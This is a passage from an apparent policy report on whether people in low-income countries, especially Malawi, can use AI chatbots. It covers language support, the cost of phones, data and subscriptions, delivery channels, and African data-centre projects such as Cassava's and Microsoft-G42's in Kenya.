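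Krio is worse off. FLORES-200, a translation test set, covers 57 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, but not Krio. Azime and colleagues put every African language outside that set in their lowest category of readiness, "foundational support needed", except Nigerian Pidgin, a creole whose similarity to other languages helps models apply what they have learned from them. Krio also takes much of its vocabulary from English, so a model may handle it better than the amount of Krio text would suggest, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

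Many people would rather talk than type, and some can't read, but using speech adds another place for errors. A voice service turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model, and reads the answer aloud. If the first stage transcribes 90% of questions correctly, and the model answers 90% of those correctly, only about 81% of callers get a correct answer.

The software company Gooey.AI reported better results on its page *Sign Manifesto*. In December 2025 it combined speech recognition tuned for African languages with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and measured 85% to 96% accuracy in Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda. Replies took 4 to 10 seconds, which is quick enough for a phone service. The result is particularly encouraging for Rwanda, because Kinyarwanda is the only one of the three that is mainly a low-income country's language. But Gooey.AI sells the technology it tested, and an independent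 test with regional accents and background noise would be more convincing. The tuning also requires someone to collect recordings of people speaking the language.

### Does language hold back use?

If AI works less well in a language, one would expect fewer of its speakers to use it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Microsoft's usage estimates for 147 countries. It sorts languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mostly by how much web text exists in each, and labels each country by its dominant language.

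In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the low-resource countries, against 21.3% elsewhere. Low-resource countries also tend to be poorer and less connected, so the team adjusted for GDP per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. The main estimate, which gave more weight to the other countries that most resembled the low-resource ones, was a remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). By this estimate, about 12% of working-age people in the low-resource countries would have used AI without the language barrier, instead of about 10%.

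More than four-fifths of the raw gap therefore disappears after the adjustment, and the rest is uncertain. Four estimates of the effect range from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the intervals for two of them just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group provides about as much information as 21 countries would.

Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent barrier to the use of AI. They may well be right, but a comparison of countries can't establish this. Countries where low-resource languages dominate may also differ in literacy, the price of mobile data or computer ownership, and they didn't adjust for any of these. Computer ownership matters especially here because Microsoft uses the number of computers per person to calculate its estimate of AI use.

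The language labels are also questionable. The team had GPT-5 pick out each country's dominant language from the *CIA World Factbook*. This put Kenya in the high-resource group and Ghana in the low-resource one, though English is an official language in both. Benin is high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource, though both use French. The team found similar or larger effects when it changed the classification rules, which is somewhat reassuring. The evidence is weaker still for low-income countries, because only three of them have their own usage estimates.

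In Microsoft's technical paper, Misra and colleagues found that people online in poorly connected countries use AI slightly more than people online elsewhere. This seems to be evidence against a language barrier, but the first people to get online in a poor country often know English or French, so they may never face the barrier that would stop their neighbours.

Records of conversations support this explanation. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mainly wrote in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

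Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with scores on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam in many languages. Five African languages averaged 41.3% across 15 models, against 64.6% for 12 languages of Europe and the Americas. People used languages that scored below about 65% less than a hundredth as often as English, and above that level use rose with the score. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim. The pattern looks like a threshold below which people give up on their own language, but people who went to school in English may simply be used to typing in it, however well the model handles Yoruba. The data come from 2024 and cover only people who came back to the chatbot at least a few times, so they leave out anyone who tried it once in Chichewa and stopped.

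Daepp and Slaughter suggest tracking AI use in a country when a new model suddenly improves in its language, which would be a better test. Microsoft describes something like this in South Korea, where AI use rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Use also grew faster in Japan as models improved in Japanese. Other things changed at the same time, including national policy in Japan, and both countries are rich and well connected. A similar jump in Rwanda after models improved in Kinyarwanda would be much stronger evidence for low-income countries.

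### Collecting data, or waiting for better models

Models have improved quickly in African languages without a large public effort to collect data for them, which is the case for waiting rather than starting one. GPT-4o's Yoruba score on the science test was more than double GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A model can learn chemistry from English pages and then needs only enough Yoruba to understand the question and express the answer. In Japanese, the gap with English on MMLU fell from 20 points to 9 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on a harder version GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. But Japanese is one of the languages with the most text online, so its gap could close without anyone collecting more. Krio has far less, so its gap may not close the same way.

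Misra, Zamir and colleagues disagree, writing that high-quality training data is "the only solution" and that "there is no workaround". That claim is too strong, given what models can already do in Swahili. The World Bank more modestly calls for "deliberate investment" in text and local AI development.

Masakhane's results allow a rough test of how model size alone affects the gap between English and African languages. The larger version of Google's Gemma 2 has three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smaller one. On AfroBench-Lite, the larger version scored 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages, against 70.0 and 39.6 for the smaller one, so the gap widened from 30 points to 37. Most of the widening came from one task, recognising what a user wants. Without that task, the larger version scored about four points higher in both English and the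 African languages, and the gap stayed at about 34. Gemma 3, a later model of the same size as the larger Gemma 2, scored 52.6 in the African languages and about the same as its predecessor in English. This suggests that the gap narrowed because of something other than size, perhaps the training data. These models are small by 2026 standards, and two comparisons can't settle the question for much larger ones.

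The big companies' progress is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says only that it trains Claude on public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. If a new model is better in Yoruba, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from scale or from Yoruba text that the company bought or produced. Gains that seem to come from scale alone may owe a good deal to deliberate data collection.

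The questions and code for NILEAGI-SUB are public, as is OpenAI's translated science test. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo's government has asked citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models that suit the country's languages. Recordings matter particularly because even a bigger language model can't learn from text how a language sounds. Togo only left the low-income group in 2026, so its request could be a useful trial for poorer countries. Whether it works will depend on how many people contribute and whether model-makers use what they send.

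The largest effort is a joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which the Gates Foundation published in 2026. It lists about 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane. Some are based in low-income countries, such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Sunbird AI in Uganda. The partners aim for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are now under-represented to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. They plan to build open language data, publish benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent.

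This plan addresses the main causes of poor quality, and the benchmarks would let outsiders check progress. However, it includes no funding amounts and sets no standard for how good a tool must be before a person counts as able to use it. The target of 3.4 billion people is also more than twice Africa's population, so most of them live elsewhere, and partners could reach many of them by serving the larger languages of Asia. Publishing a separate score for each language would show whether the tools had also improved in Chichewa and Krio.

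## What it takes to use a chatbot in Malawi: electricity, phone, data and price

A chatbot that works perfectly in Chichewa is no use to people who can't reach it. Suppose a farmer in a village in southern Malawi, a low-income country of 21.6 million people, wants to ask a chatbot why her maize leaves are turning yellow. She needs a service that operates in her country, a charged phone, a signal, a data bundle and possibly a subscription. Figures for Malawi show how likely she is to have each of these.

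OpenAI and Anthropic both include Malawi among the countries they serve. Some other low-income countries had less access in early 2025, when neither company served North Korea or Syria, and Anthropic also did not serve Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan or Sudan. The United States has since lifted most of its sanctions on Syria, which removes one obstacle there.

### Power and a signal

Only 25.9% of Malawians have electricity, according to the World Bank's *In Malawi, Expanded Electricity Access Is Improving Livelihood and Creating Business Opportunities* (2026). In 2019, 11% did. The national grid supplies 11.3% of the population, and off-grid sources, such as solar home systems, supply the other 14.6%. The grid reaches 56.5% of urban households but 3.8% of rural ones, so our farmer almost certainly isn't connected to it. Connected households can lose power too. Malawian press reports carried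 by allAfrica in April and May 2026 described nationwide blackouts.

Yet two-thirds of Malawian adults own a mobile phone, so roughly 40% or more of adults must own one without having power at home. They charge it elsewhere, and the World Bank lists phone-charging shops among the small businesses that new connections have made possible. Lacking electricity at home therefore mostly means walking somewhere to charge the phone and paying for it. This is a bigger burden for smartphone owners, because a smartphone usually needs charging every day or two, while a basic phone can last much longer.

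Network coverage is a smaller problem. *Driving digital transformation of the economy in Malawi* (2026), a study by the mobile operators' association GSMA, finds that 3G reaches 92% of the population and 4G reaches 87%. In rural areas, 4G reaches 71%.

The industry separates two groups of people who don't use mobile internet. The coverage gap is the share of people who live outside the reach of any mobile broadband network. The usage gap is the share who live within reach of one and still don't use it:

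usage gap = share of people covered − share of people using mobile internet

About 80% of Malawians have a mobile network they don't use (the 92% with coverage minus the 12.5% who use it). Only 8% are offline because they have no signal, a tenth as many. Worldwide, GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) put these shares at 38% and 4%.

The same pattern holds across much of Africa, as Baburajan (2026) reports in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*. Between 2015 and 2025, 4G coverage grew from 7% of the continent's population to 83%, but the share of people using mobile internet on their own device rose only from 14% to 28%. Central Africa is an exception because 24% of people there still live outside mobile broadband coverage, compared with 5% in Eastern Africa. Building more masts would therefore help more in a country like Chad than in Malawi.

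| Requirement | Malawi | Wider comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 25.9% | 92% of the world |
| Mobile broadband signal | 92% | 92% of Africa |
| Owns a mobile phone | 66% of adults | 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries |
| Owns a smartphone | 25% of adults | 24% of Africa's population |
| Uses the internet on any device | 27.7% | 32% in low-income countries |
| Uses mobile internet on own device | 12.5% | 28% of Africa |

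The figures for low-income countries come from ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Its estimate of internet use in those countries rose from 23% to 32% in a year, but ITU revises older estimates as new data arrive, so the rise doesn't mean that a tenth of the population came online in that year.

### How many Malawians are online?

Estimates of internet use in Malawi range from 12.5% to 68%, mostly because they define it differently. GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on their own device, which leaves out anyone who borrows a phone or uses a computer at work. Another estimate, 27.7%, counts use on any device. Afrobarometer's *Leave no Malawian offline* reports a similar figure from a 2024 survey of adults. It found that 26% went online at least a few times a month, the second-lowest rate among 38 African countries, and 71% never did.

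Malawi's own 2023 survey, by the telecoms regulator and the statistics office, is the outlier. Nyirenda, in *68% of Malawians have access to internet*, reports that it found 68% have "access" through phones and computers. Access is broader than use, since a person could have it through a relative's phone. The 68% figure is hard to reconcile with a survey a year later in which 71% of adults never go online, so the lower figures are a safer guide to who could use a chatbot.

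GSMA and Afrobarometer also differ on smartphones. GSMA says 33% of the population uses one, but only 12.5% use mobile internet, which would mean that most smartphone users don't. Afrobarometer's estimate of 25% of adults fits the other data better. Adults are less than two-thirds of Malawi's population, so a quarter of them is at most 16% of everybody, which is close to 12.5%. If that is right, nearly everyone in Malawi who gets a smartphone goes online with it, and the main barrier is not having one.

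### Why people with a signal stay offline

Surveys mostly support that reading. In the low- and middle-income countries that GSMA surveyed for its September 2026 report, people gave the cost of a handset as the biggest barrier, followed by a lack of digital skills. Baburajan reports that about 70% of Africans in the usage gap own no mobile device. According to the World Bank, adults without a smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia overwhelmingly say the reason is that they can't afford one.

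Giving phones away solves less than this suggests. The World Bank cites research in Malawi and Tanzania in which women who received free devices often sold them or had them taken over by a family member. For a household short of food, selling the phone may be the sensible choice. In Malawi, 74% of men and 57% of women own a mobile phone, and the gap between men and women in internet use has widened since 2008, to 15 percentage points. Afrobarometer attributes this partly to differences in schooling and phone ownership, so our farmer's chances are worse than the national averages.

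Skills matter even for people who have a device. Microsoft estimates that in the Global South, 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% use the internet, 48.2% have basic digital skills and 15.4% of working-age people use AI. In the North, 70.1% have basic digital skills and 27.5% of working-age people use AI. If all AI users have basic digital skills, 32% of skilled people in the South use AI, against 39% in the North. The North's rate is then about 1.2 times the South's among skilled people, compared with 1.8 times overall. Most of the gap in AI use therefore comes from differences in electricity, internet use and digital skills.

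### The price of a phone

An entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024, or 26% of a month's GDP per person, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. That works out to an average income of $150 a month. Malawi's average is much lower, at roughly $50 a month, or about half the World Bank's ceiling for a low-income country ($1,175 a year). A $39 phone would take about 78% of a month's income there.

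TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People* reports that GSMA considers a device affordable if it costs 15% to 20% of monthly GDP per person. In Malawi, where the average monthly income is $50, that means $7.50 to $10, and nobody in the industry is proposing a smartphone at that price. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) reports that in March 2026 GSMA announced trials of a $40 4G phone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Four of those countries are low-income. Malawi isn't included in the trials, and the phone would cost 80% of the average monthly income there.

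Phones are also getting more expensive, partly because phone makers have to compete with AI data centres for memory chips. GSMA's September release reports that memory prices more than doubled in the two quarters to early 2026, then rose by another 80% to 90% in the second quarter, which is at least a 3.6-fold increase in under a year. CCS Insight's *Global Smartphone Market to Decline 15% in 2026 amid Memory Chip Crisis* (2026) reports that by June some entry-level phones cost over 50% more than a year earlier. GSMA had hoped for phones at $20 to $30, but now says those prices are out of reach. Its director general told AFP that many manufacturers have cut back on low-end devices, according to The Standard's *AI-driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online*.

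The government could lower prices a little by cutting taxes. Malawi charges 17.5% value-added tax on smartphones and a 10% surtax on internet services, and the information minister wants to review the VAT and remove the surtax, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi targets smartphone tax relief*. Scrapping the VAT would cut the price of a phone by about 15% (17.5 ÷ 117.5), which wouldn't offset a 50% rise. GSMA also campaigns for lower taxes, which would benefit its members as well as their customers.

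Credit may do more, because it lets people who can't afford a phone upfront pay in small installments. In Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, the operator Safaricom has financed more than 2 million smartphones since 2020, with payments starting at 20 shillings (about $0.15) a day. Thirty days of payments at that rate come to $4.50, or 9% of $50. Rwanda, a low-income country, distributed more than 100,000 phones in three months by combining subsidies with operators' finance. Rwanda's program is the more relevant precedent for Malawi, though a government or donor would have to pay the subsidy.

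### A monthly budget

Suppose our farmer has $50 a month and buys a $39 phone that lasts three years. The phone costs her $1.08 a month. She also pays for ten charges at a shop, at an assumed 10 cents each. ITU finds that a standard mobile data package costs a median of 6.1% of monthly income per person in the least developed countries, a United Nations category that includes Malawi. At that share, she would pay $3.05. The last column shows the same costs for someone at the top of the low-income group.

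| Monthly cost | Amount | Share of $50 | Share of $98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone, spread over three years | $1.08 | 2% | 1% |
| Charging | $1.00 | 2% | 1% |
| Data | $3.05 | 6% | 3% |
| Total with a free chatbot | $5.13 | 10% | 5% |
| Total with ChatGPT Go at $8 | $13.13 | 26% | 13% |
| Total with a $20 subscription | $25.13 | 50% | 26% |

Our farmer cannot afford ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro, which usually cost $20 a month. An American on the average income of about $83,000 a year spends 0.3% of it on the same subscription. The same share of the farmer's income would be 15 cents a month.

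OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees ($4 to $5) a month. It extended the plan worldwide in January 2026 at $8 in the United States, with lower prices in some markets. Even at $5, the plan would take a tenth of her income. She would also need a way to pay. About 48% of Malawians actively use mobile money, the country's most advanced digital service, but an overseas subscription typically requires a bank card. Dollar subscriptions also require foreign exchange, and ITWeb Africa's *Malawi faces massive digital gap* reports that the country is short of it.

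That leaves the free tier, which can answer a question about maize. When OpenAI made Go available worldwide, the plan offered ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free version, and a longer memory of past conversations. A free user who reaches the limit has to wait or continue with a weaker model. OpenAI has also started showing adverts on the free and Go plans, beginning in the United States. More expensive plans allow more use of the strongest reasoning models. So a Malawian on the free tier can use AI, but may not be using a frontier model for hard questions and long tasks such as software development.

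Many Malawians have less to spend than the average income suggests. A wage earner may support several people, and much of a farmer's income is food the family grows and eats. GSMA estimates that an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. The average person in Malawi would pay about as large a share, so the poorest fifth there would pay far more.

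The budget may, however, overstate the cost of data. The TelecomLead article on the usage gap puts mobile data at about 2% of monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa, though the region includes richer countries than Malawi. Text chats also use little data. If each question and answer used 50 kilobytes, 600 of them a month would use 30 megabytes, less than 1% of the 3.4 gigabytes that an average mobile subscription in a low-income country carries. Somebody who buys only a small bundle could still chat every day. People also use their phones for mobile money and calls to family, so it would be unfair to count a phone's whole cost as a cost of using the chatbot.

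### When an organisation pays

Many development projects avoid subscriptions. A charity or ministry builds a service on a company's model, pays for each token and lets people use it free. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, an exchange with 500 tokens in and 300 out costs 2 cents, or more in a language that takes more tokens. Thirty exchanges a month would cost the project 60 cents per person, about an eighth of what our farmer pays for her phone, charging and data.

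A person would have to make 400 such exchanges a month before the $8 plan became cheaper than paying by the token, and 1,000 before the $20 plan did. Paying by the token is therefore much cheaper for occasional questions about crops or a child's fever. It also lets the organisation choose a stronger model than a free user would get.

At that price per person, a service with 100,000 users would pay $60,000 a month, or $720,000 a year. It would also have to pay for staff, messages and somebody to check the answers. A cheaper model would cut the token bill but might give worse answers. The farmer has access only as long as the grant lasts.

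### WhatsApp, text messages, calls and offline models

An organisation that pays also has to choose how to deliver the chatbot. WhatsApp is an obvious choice because many people with smartphones already use it and messages need little data. But in October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed its terms to bar companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business tools from 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from the app. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union challenged the rule, and in March 2026 Meta said it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee, which did not help users in Malawi.

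The rule still allows businesses to use AI for customer service. Farming or health advisers run by charities don't seem to be Meta's target either, but the rule could still cover them because it depends on whether AI is the main function of the service. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remains available inside WhatsApp, and Meta launched it in Malawi in English in April 2024. It is therefore the easiest general chatbot to reach for Malawians who use WhatsApp and read English.

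A service that works by text message or call can reach more than twice as many people as one that needs a smartphone. In Afrobarometer's survey, 66% of adults own a phone of some kind and 25% own a smartphone. A text message holds 160 characters, so a 300-word answer of about 1,800 characters takes 12 messages. The traditional spelling of Chichewa includes the letter *ŵ*, which isn't in the standard alphabet for text messages. A message that contains it holds only 70 characters, and the same answer then takes 27 messages. A text service would work better if it dropped the accent and kept its answers short.

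Phone calls are probably the best channel for the poorest users because they require no reading, data or smartphone. The organisation has to pay for the minutes if the calls are to be free, and the speech recognition has to work in Chichewa on a poor line. OpenAI opened a telephone line to ChatGPT in December 2024, but only for callers in the United States and Canada.

Offline models need a connection once, to download the model, and none afterwards. The size of the file is easy to work out:

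size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A compressed model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 1 gigabyte. Downloading it would use nearly a third of the data that an average subscription in a low-income country uses in a month. The phone then has to hold the model in its working memory, which is scarce on the cheapest smartphones and has jumped in price. Small open models have also scored poorly in African languages. A laptop in a clinic or school that many people could share over local Wi-Fi looks more practical than a model on each phone.

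### Will falling prices solve the problem?

One reason for optimism is that the price of a given level of AI has fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, which did nearly as well on many tests, at $0.15, a 200-fold fall in sixteen months. Prices for the newest models have fallen far less, but a farmer asking about maize may not need the newest model. If the price of a given level keeps falling, organisations will soon be able to answer her questions for almost nothing.

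That argument is right about the cost of AI, but AI is a small part of the total cost. Even with a free chatbot, she still needs about $5 a month for the rest. If an organisation pays 60 cents a month for her questions, a 90% fall in token prices saves 54 cents, about 9% of the combined cost. A 50% rise in the price of her phone would cancel that saving.

Data is getting cheaper. Landlocked developing countries as a group met ITU's target in 2026, with a median price below 2% of income per person, although the least developed countries are still at three times that level. ITU (2025) finds that people use the internet more where data takes a smaller share of income, though people in richer countries also have other reasons to be online. Electricity is spreading, and Malawi's government aims to reach 70% of the population by 2030, but progress worldwide has slowed. According to ESMAP's *Access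 to Electricity*, the number of people without power fell by 19 million from 2022 to 2023 and by 11 million the year after, to 655 million. Phones were getting slightly more expensive even before the memory shortage. The median entry-level price in low- and middle-income countries rose from $50 in 2023 to $54 in 2024.

The spread of 4G suggests that a fall in one price would not be enough to bring people online quickly. Operators nearly eliminated gaps in 4G coverage in ten years, but internet use in Africa rose by only 1.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of Africans would not be using mobile internet on their own device until about 2041.

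With present policies, GSMA expects the number of mobile internet users in Malawi to increase from 2.8 million in 2025 to 4.2 million in 2030. If the government adopts all of GSMA's recommendations, including lower taxes and cheaper smartphones, the number would reach about 5 million. With the population growing by 2.6% a year, that would be roughly 20% of Malawians, below the minister's target of at least 30%. Another 75% would still live within reach of a network but not use mobile internet.

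## Where the computing power is, and what African data centres change

When the farmer in Malawi asks a chatbot about her maize, the chips that compute the answer are almost certainly on another continent. African governments and companies want more of those chips in Africa. Two of the best-known plans are Cassava Technologies' "AI factories", which started in South Africa, and a geothermal-powered data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 promised to build in Kenya. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country and Kenya a lower-middle-income one, and these plans include low-income countries mainly as possible customers.

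### Who has the chips

The most recent count, *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 18%. The figure for China is less certain than the US one because customs records miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks make up roughly a third of China's compute.

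Microsoft puts the two countries' combined share of all data-centre capacity at 86%, but that includes ordinary servers for email and bank records. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Africa hosts 0.6% of global data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Its share of AI chips is probably smaller. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a rough total of 15,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) for Africa. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. If each African GPU matches an H100, Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the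 world's people, has about 0.09% of its AI compute.

Most African data centres are in a few middle-income countries. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. Among low-income countries, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have four each and Rwanda has three, out of about 259 on the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Few of these buildings hold AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud sites offering GPUs in only 30 countries. They called countries without any a "Compute Desert".

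The location of chips is a poor guide to who can use them, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large clusters are available through the cloud, so their users can be anywhere. A developer in Kigali can rent a chip in Ireland within minutes if they have an internet connection, a bank card and enough dollars.

### Cassava's AI factories

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs fibre networks and data centres across Africa. It plans to build "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres built for AI. These would hold 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five countries and cost $720 million, according to New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). The countries are South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, none of which is low-income.

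Cassava has opened two sites. It announced the launch of the South African one in March 2026, and in September it launched Egypt's first with Vodafone. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Cape Town site is running at full capacity and that Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion, mostly to buy more chips. The talks may not lead to a deal. The full site suggests demand, though a small data centre fills easily. The search for money suggests that much of the expansion is still to come.

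The plan would nearly double Africa's stock of GPUs, but it is tiny by world standards. Stanford HAI finds that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, so the world added about 12 million H100-equivalents in the year before its total reached 17.1 million. At that pace, the world adds 12,000 H100s in about nine hours. If Cassava buys newer chips worth two or three H100s each, the world would add the same computing power in about a day.

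Cassava's customers are businesses, governments and other service providers. Its Egyptian site rents GPUs to government bodies and companies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Since October, Cassava has also been installing Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, which customers can use without managing the chips. *Cassava scales its AI offerings* (Gibson, 2026) describes the service as aimed at enterprises and service providers. In November, Cassava signed a memorandum with Mauritius Telecom to widen access to compute and AI education (XOL Africa, 2026, *Cassava Technologies, Mauritius Telecom partner to expand AI infrastructure and education*). A farmer or a nurse would benefit only through an organisation that builds something on Cassava's services.

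The best available guide to the price is the market rate for renting an Nvidia H100 in Africa, which was about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32, according to Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks these prices. In the allAfrica article, Rees attributes the difference to limited supply and high energy costs. Energy can't explain much of it. A training chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, and cooling might bring that to 1.8. Even if African electricity cost 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour than elsewhere, that would account for only 36 cents of the $6.23 hourly gap. Limited supply probably explains far more, in which case Cassava could bring prices down by expanding.

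### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

President William Ruto announced the Kenyan project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42 would invest $1 billion in a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. Microsoft would use it to sell Azure cloud services to governments and businesses across East Africa from May 2026.

By then, the developers had not broken ground and the project was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* noted that Microsoft's website listed no East African cloud region, so there was no service to use and no price for it. In September, the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still called the project the company's "Most Stalled African Project".

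Ruto blamed electricity, saying Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to run it. The figures support a weaker claim. Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, said the data centre would start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000. Kenya produces around 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at its peak. The first phase would have added about 4% to peak demand, which the country could probably have managed. The full version would have added about 42% and needed well over the roughly 600 megawatts Kenya has to spare.

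The $1 billion investment wouldn't have paid for the full version either. Epoch AI estimates the hardware for a planned 700-megawatt site near Atlanta at $13 billion, or about $19 million per megawatt. At that rate, $1 billion buys roughly 50 megawatts. The argument over half the country's power was therefore about a later phase that would have cost many times more.

The companies wanted Kenya to share the risk of that later phase. Okoth said that G42 sought state guarantees for the whole expansion, which would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that talks stalled over guaranteed annual capacity payments, under which a government typically pays for an agreed amount of computing each year whether or not it uses it. Kenya's Treasury never approved the funding. The refusal looks sensible because the country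 had no obvious use for a gigawatt of computing, but Kenya also lost a first phase that it might have been able to power.

Smaller projects have made more progress. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City in Kenya in September 2025. By a 2025 industry estimate, all of East Africa's data centres together were drawing only 30 megawatts. The United Nations Development Programme has put "AI Compute Nodes" on small renewable grids in Kenya, South Africa and Rwanda, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. The Rwandan project is a rare case of AI chips going to a low-income country.

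### What local chips are good for

A farmer in Malawi doesn't need chips in her own country to use a chatbot. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the route to a European data centre is 12,000 kilometres long, the round trip takes 0.12 seconds. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second needs 6 seconds for a 300-token answer, so running the model in Malawi would cut her wait by about 2%. It wouldn't give her a better model either, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide where their strongest models run, and a new data centre in Africa doesn't change that.

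Local hosting helps when an undersea cable breaks. In March 2024, damage to several cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in more than ten countries, and a service hosted inside one of those countries could have kept running.

Training on local data is the use that supporters of African data centres mention most. Awonusi (2026) argues in *The grid inside the grid* that African researchers and firms "cannot participate meaningfully in artificial intelligence" if they must rent all their computing power abroad. But the data can usually be sent abroad for training. Suppose a university needs 8 chips for 100 hours to adapt a speech-recognition model to Chichewa. At the May prices, that costs $10,840 in Africa and $5,856 elsewhere. Unless somebody subsidises the African chips, the university is better off training the model abroad, even with some extra transit fees and compliance work,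 which Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) lists among the costs of working overseas.

The law can change that. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator allows otherwise, so a hospital there may not be free to send patient records to Ireland. Sending them to Cape Town raises the same problem, even though Cassava promises to keep data within African borders, because the law requires storage in Rwanda itself. A hospital that needs local chips needs very few. At Cassava's planned cost of $60,000 per chip ($720 million ÷ 12,000), a machine with eight GPUs costs about $480,000, and it could run a mid-sized open model for many clinics.

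For a country like Malawi, payment may be a stronger reason to have local data centres. Foreign cloud companies generally bill in dollars, which Malawi is short of. A university that has kwacha but no dollars could rent from a local provider that accepts kwacha, even at a higher price. The provider still has to buy its chips from Nvidia in dollars, though, so it faces the shortage instead of the customer and charges more when the kwacha falls.

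Bargaining power is the hardest benefit to assess. A government with its own chips can keep basic services running if a foreign supplier raises prices or withdraws, so it can negotiate harder. But *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that keeping data in a country can give an exaggerated impression of control, because real control depends on who owns and supplies the equipment. The CLOUD Act, an American law, can oblige American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so Microsoft's data centre in Kenya would have kept Kenyan data in Kenya but still within reach of American courts. Cassava is African-owned but depends on one American chip designer, a weakness that Whitehead (2026) points out in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier*.

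Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told Euronews that AI sovereignty doesn't require a country to work alone (*‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief*, 2026). Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the alternative, but the view is right for small countries.

### What the same money could buy

The case for owning chips depends mostly on how busy they are. A rough test compares the cost of a chip with the cost of renting one for as long as it would last:

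break-even use = cost per chip ÷ (rental price per hour × hours in its working life)

If a chip costs $60,000, rents for $7.32 an hour and lasts five years (43,800 hours), owning it is cheaper than renting abroad when it is busy more than 19% of the time. A large customer might negotiate a rental price one-third as high, which would raise the break-even point to 56%. Electricity and staff costs push both figures up.

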